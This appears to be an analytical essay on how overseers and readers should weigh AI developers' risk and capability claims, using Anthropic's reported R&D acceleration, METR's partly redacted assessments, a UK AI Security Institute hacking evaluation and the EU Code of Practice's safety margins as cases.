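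According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote privately that its central estimate was just below 2 and was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private numbers for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

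The public statement wasn't false if Anthropic's central estimate was right, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. If, for example, the estimate was 1.95 and the uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, "below 2" would be the likelier answer, but the true figure would have a 43% chance of being above 2.

An outside reader couldn't have recovered this by adding a safety margin, because "not yet by a factor of 2" gives no specific estimate to add it to. Like the "lower" message in the cheap talk model, the phrase covers a range of values. A reader who considered every value between 1 and 2 equally likely would have acted on 1.5, while a reader of the private report would have acted on something close to 2.

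Bunching is a pattern across many reports, so a single figure just on the favorable side of a threshold can't establish it, even though it looks similar. The Gujarat study could show bunching because it covered hundreds of plants and had independent measurements to compare with the audits. Here there is only one report, and the company's private estimate was on the same side of the threshold as its public claim.

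Chance is also a realistic explanation, because a company whose research is speeding up has to pass through "just under 2" at some point. Suppose a company's acceleration rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 over a year, and the company reports honestly every six months. It spends about five weeks between 1.9 and 2.0, so there is a 20% chance that a report falls in that period.

Anthropic did not play down every risk in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by how much bad news Anthropic had volunteered, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That is a reasonable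 reading of a candid report, but a careful opportunist would also volunteer some bad news.

To show intent, an investigator would need more evidence, such as internal messages about the wording or the same pattern at many other thresholds. Anthropic also sets the thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Anyone looking for bunching over several years would have to account for such changes.

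### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold since

By the autumn, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

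The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Park's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of the assessment, reports that scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 29, an acceleration by a factor of about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

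Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. This seems likely, though METR compared current progress with the average over an earlier period, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much had been 18 points a year, a rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. METR also had to guess how much of the current acceleration was due to AI, and put it at about 80%.

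News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Who controls what an evaluator publishes

METR could correct the August claim because Anthropic showed it private material. Anthropic also controlled how much of that material METR could publish, and the terms changed from one review to the next.

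| | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Misalignment section of the August report (October) | Research acceleration (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR worked mainly from | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Training metrics, scores for unreleased models, staff interviews |
| Anthropic could | Review and edit the text | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
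| Result | METR signed off on the final text | No redactions; minor changes after feedback | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (METR, 2026) describes the September terms. METR was not paid for the work. It also ran a few tests of its own, with access to the model for ten business days. The October terms are in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and said they had not changed any of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

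A company's veto over publication does harm when it keeps a critical review from readers or leads an evaluator to soften one to get it published. It does little harm to a published favorable review, as long as the evaluator wrote it without worrying about the veto. If readers know that a company has commissioned a review, they can at least ask what happened to it.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The announcement followed September's White House accord.

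The November assessment was a separate project with narrower access. According to Park, METR had to request material item by item, and Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked for 11 weeks on Anthropic's computers, without pay. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on October 22, and the public version is a redacted summary.

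METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to state prominently that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though it had been able to share its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could still say in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

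METR's disclosure is useful because it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing. They still can't tell whether the company withheld something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to publish, which suggests that the withheld evidence wasn't reassuring.

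Park also reports that the original agreement included a check on how Anthropic divided its computing power, and that Anthropic removed the check partway through. Outsiders know about this only because METR could mention it.

METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

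Cotra had argued against this arrangement before the assessment appeared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) contends that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should mainly produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists with no stake in the industry could form their own views. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

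That last benefit matters most for discounting, because readers can't check an evaluator's verdict without seeing its evidence. METR has fewer reasons than Anthropic to slant its verdict, since it holds no shares and wasn't paid, but it needs the company's permission to do another review. A reader might therefore give METR's verdict more weight than Anthropic's, but not full weight. Congress could do better by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea and thought members should want to read the full report.

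### Warnings dismissed as strategy or hype

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. In the model's terms, Sacks was saying that Anthropic had a positive bias and that officials should discount its warnings.

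Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies. This is a fair answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but it doesn't rule out other reasons to overstate danger, such as advertising how powerful a model is.

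Sacks's argument was about the developer's bias, b, and could not establish the true risk, t, because a company can gain from a warning that is also accurate. Sacks gave officials a reason to look for other evidence, but no way to work out how much to discount the developer's reported risk.

Other skeptics questioned the numbers. When Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025, Tom's Hardware, a technology site, pointed out that the figures were unaudited and came days after the company had filed to go public. Anthropic had also said that it would slow down or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. Anthropic gives up little by making such a conditional promise, so the promise adds little to the credibility of its warning.

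A developer's warnings about risk are more credible when it gives something up. Axios reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model apparently more powerful than its best public one. Withholding a strong model means losing sales, which a company that only wanted publicity would be reluctant to do. But Anthropic wasn't slowing its development overall, and a company can still benefit from a model it uses only internally.

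AI researchers applied the most careful discount. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, treated a reported fourfold gain in productivity as very unlikely to mean that staff were really working four times as fast. It then estimated that if they were, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and the author's median forecast for an AI that could automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3.

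In explaining this discount, the author named the claim they doubted, converted it into the quantity that mattered, and said how much they would change their view if it proved true. A company that wanted to persuade them would therefore know which evidence to produce.

In hindsight, some of the skeptics underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration either, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out and also depends on computing power. A reader who started with an estimate of 1.2 and gave a developer's claim of 2 a weight of one quarter would have acted on an estimate of 1.4, which was well short if METR's estimate of about 2 is right.

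The doubts about productivity in the spring may still have been justified, because METR was measuring progress in October, with better models. But Mowshowitz thought outsiders who changed their minds in November should have listened earlier, since people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" for some time.

Those outsiders had already heard much the same claim from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned in September that AI models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Yet Cotra called METR's version the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. This suggests that readers had given little weight to Anthropic's own warnings, though the comparison is rough because METR also added a number and some new data.

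### When a large number is not an exaggeration

A reader can also mistake a difference in units for exaggeration. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This looks like a sixfold overstatement when compared with METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled.

Cotra shows why it may not be one. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labor, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find over time, which raises the figure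 to around ten times.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra stresses how uncertain the calculation is. But if an overseer divided all of Anthropic's later claims by six because "12" had turned out to be "2", it would be correcting a mistake that Anthropic hadn't made.

### A government test of an alarming claim

Officials don't have to guess a developer's motives if they can test its claims. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and said the model was too dangerous for general release. A skeptic could easily have read the announcement as advertising.

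The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation, which included a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

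The result supported Anthropic's general claim that the model was a significant advance in hacking, and an official who had dismissed the announcement as marketing would have been wrong. It didn't confirm every detail, because completing a simulated attack is a different task from finding new flaws in a browser. The sample was also small, and three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

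A test like this leaves a developer less to gain by exaggerating, because an inflated claim will soon embarrass the company if an official body tries the model within weeks. The same test would expose a developer that had called a dangerous model harmless, so the overseer doesn't need to know in advance whether the company tends to overstate or understate risk. The overseer does need access to the model, and a capability that testers can safely try out.

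### Safety margins in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest case of an official document that calls for a safety margin by name. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must set criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin when it decides whether a model meets them. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for the possibility that the model's capabilities will improve after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out everything it can do, and that someone will get around the safeguards. Companies should also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

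The Code gives no figure or formula for the margin. The company sets it and applies it to its own estimate before deciding whether to go ahead, so it is closer to an engineer's safety factor than to a discount applied by a suspicious regulator.

But the company could then understate the margin as well as the estimate. Suppose its limit for acceptable risk is 50, its honest estimate is 45, and a careful reviewer would want a margin of 10. The total is 55, so the AI model fails. The company could falsely report an estimate of 40, or it could keep the estimate at 45 and argue for a margin of 5, which brings the total to 50. Choosing a small margin is a matter of judgment, so it would be much harder to prove dishonest. In the formal model, k is lower for the margin than for the estimate.

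The AI Office can limit this by asking for the estimate and the margin separately, with reasons for each. This would also help it avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. Otherwise, if a company adds 10 to an honest estimate of 50 and the AI Office adds another 10 for the same uncertainty, the AI Office acts on 70 rather than 60.

Taking account of past accuracy is a good idea. It resembles the updating rule in which an overseer sets each margin to the last understatement. A company whose earlier assessments had missed capabilities by 5 points would add about 5 points. Both approaches work best when outsiders can find the misses independently.

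### Why nobody has measured a developer's response

None of these cases shows how a developer changes its reports when a reader discounts them more or less heavily. Anthropic planned to revise its February report after METR criticized it, but METR had pointed to particular faults rather than announcing that it would believe the company less. Anthropic's models, its threshold for automated research and its redaction policy all changed between the February and August reports, so there is no way to tell whether METR's earlier skepticism made the August report more or less candid.

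A proper test would need some developers who face a new discount, others who don't, and an independent measure of the true risk. Gujarat had 473 plants, and engineers could repeat the readings. METR's pilot in early 2026 had four companies. If an overseer picked two of the four at random for a new discount, there would be a one in six chance that those two changed their reports the most even if the discount had no effect, because there are only six possible pairs.

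An overseer could learn more from the same few companies by discounting some types of claim more than others. It might announce that, for a randomly chosen half of the capabilities on its list, it will give little weight to any result that an outside tester hasn't reproduced. It could then have testers check a sample from both halves. With five companies and eight capabilities, it would have 40 reports to compare instead of five. The reports wouldn't be fully independent, since each company has one legal team and probably one attitude to disclosure, but the overseer could see whether the same company reported more accurately where the rule was stricter.
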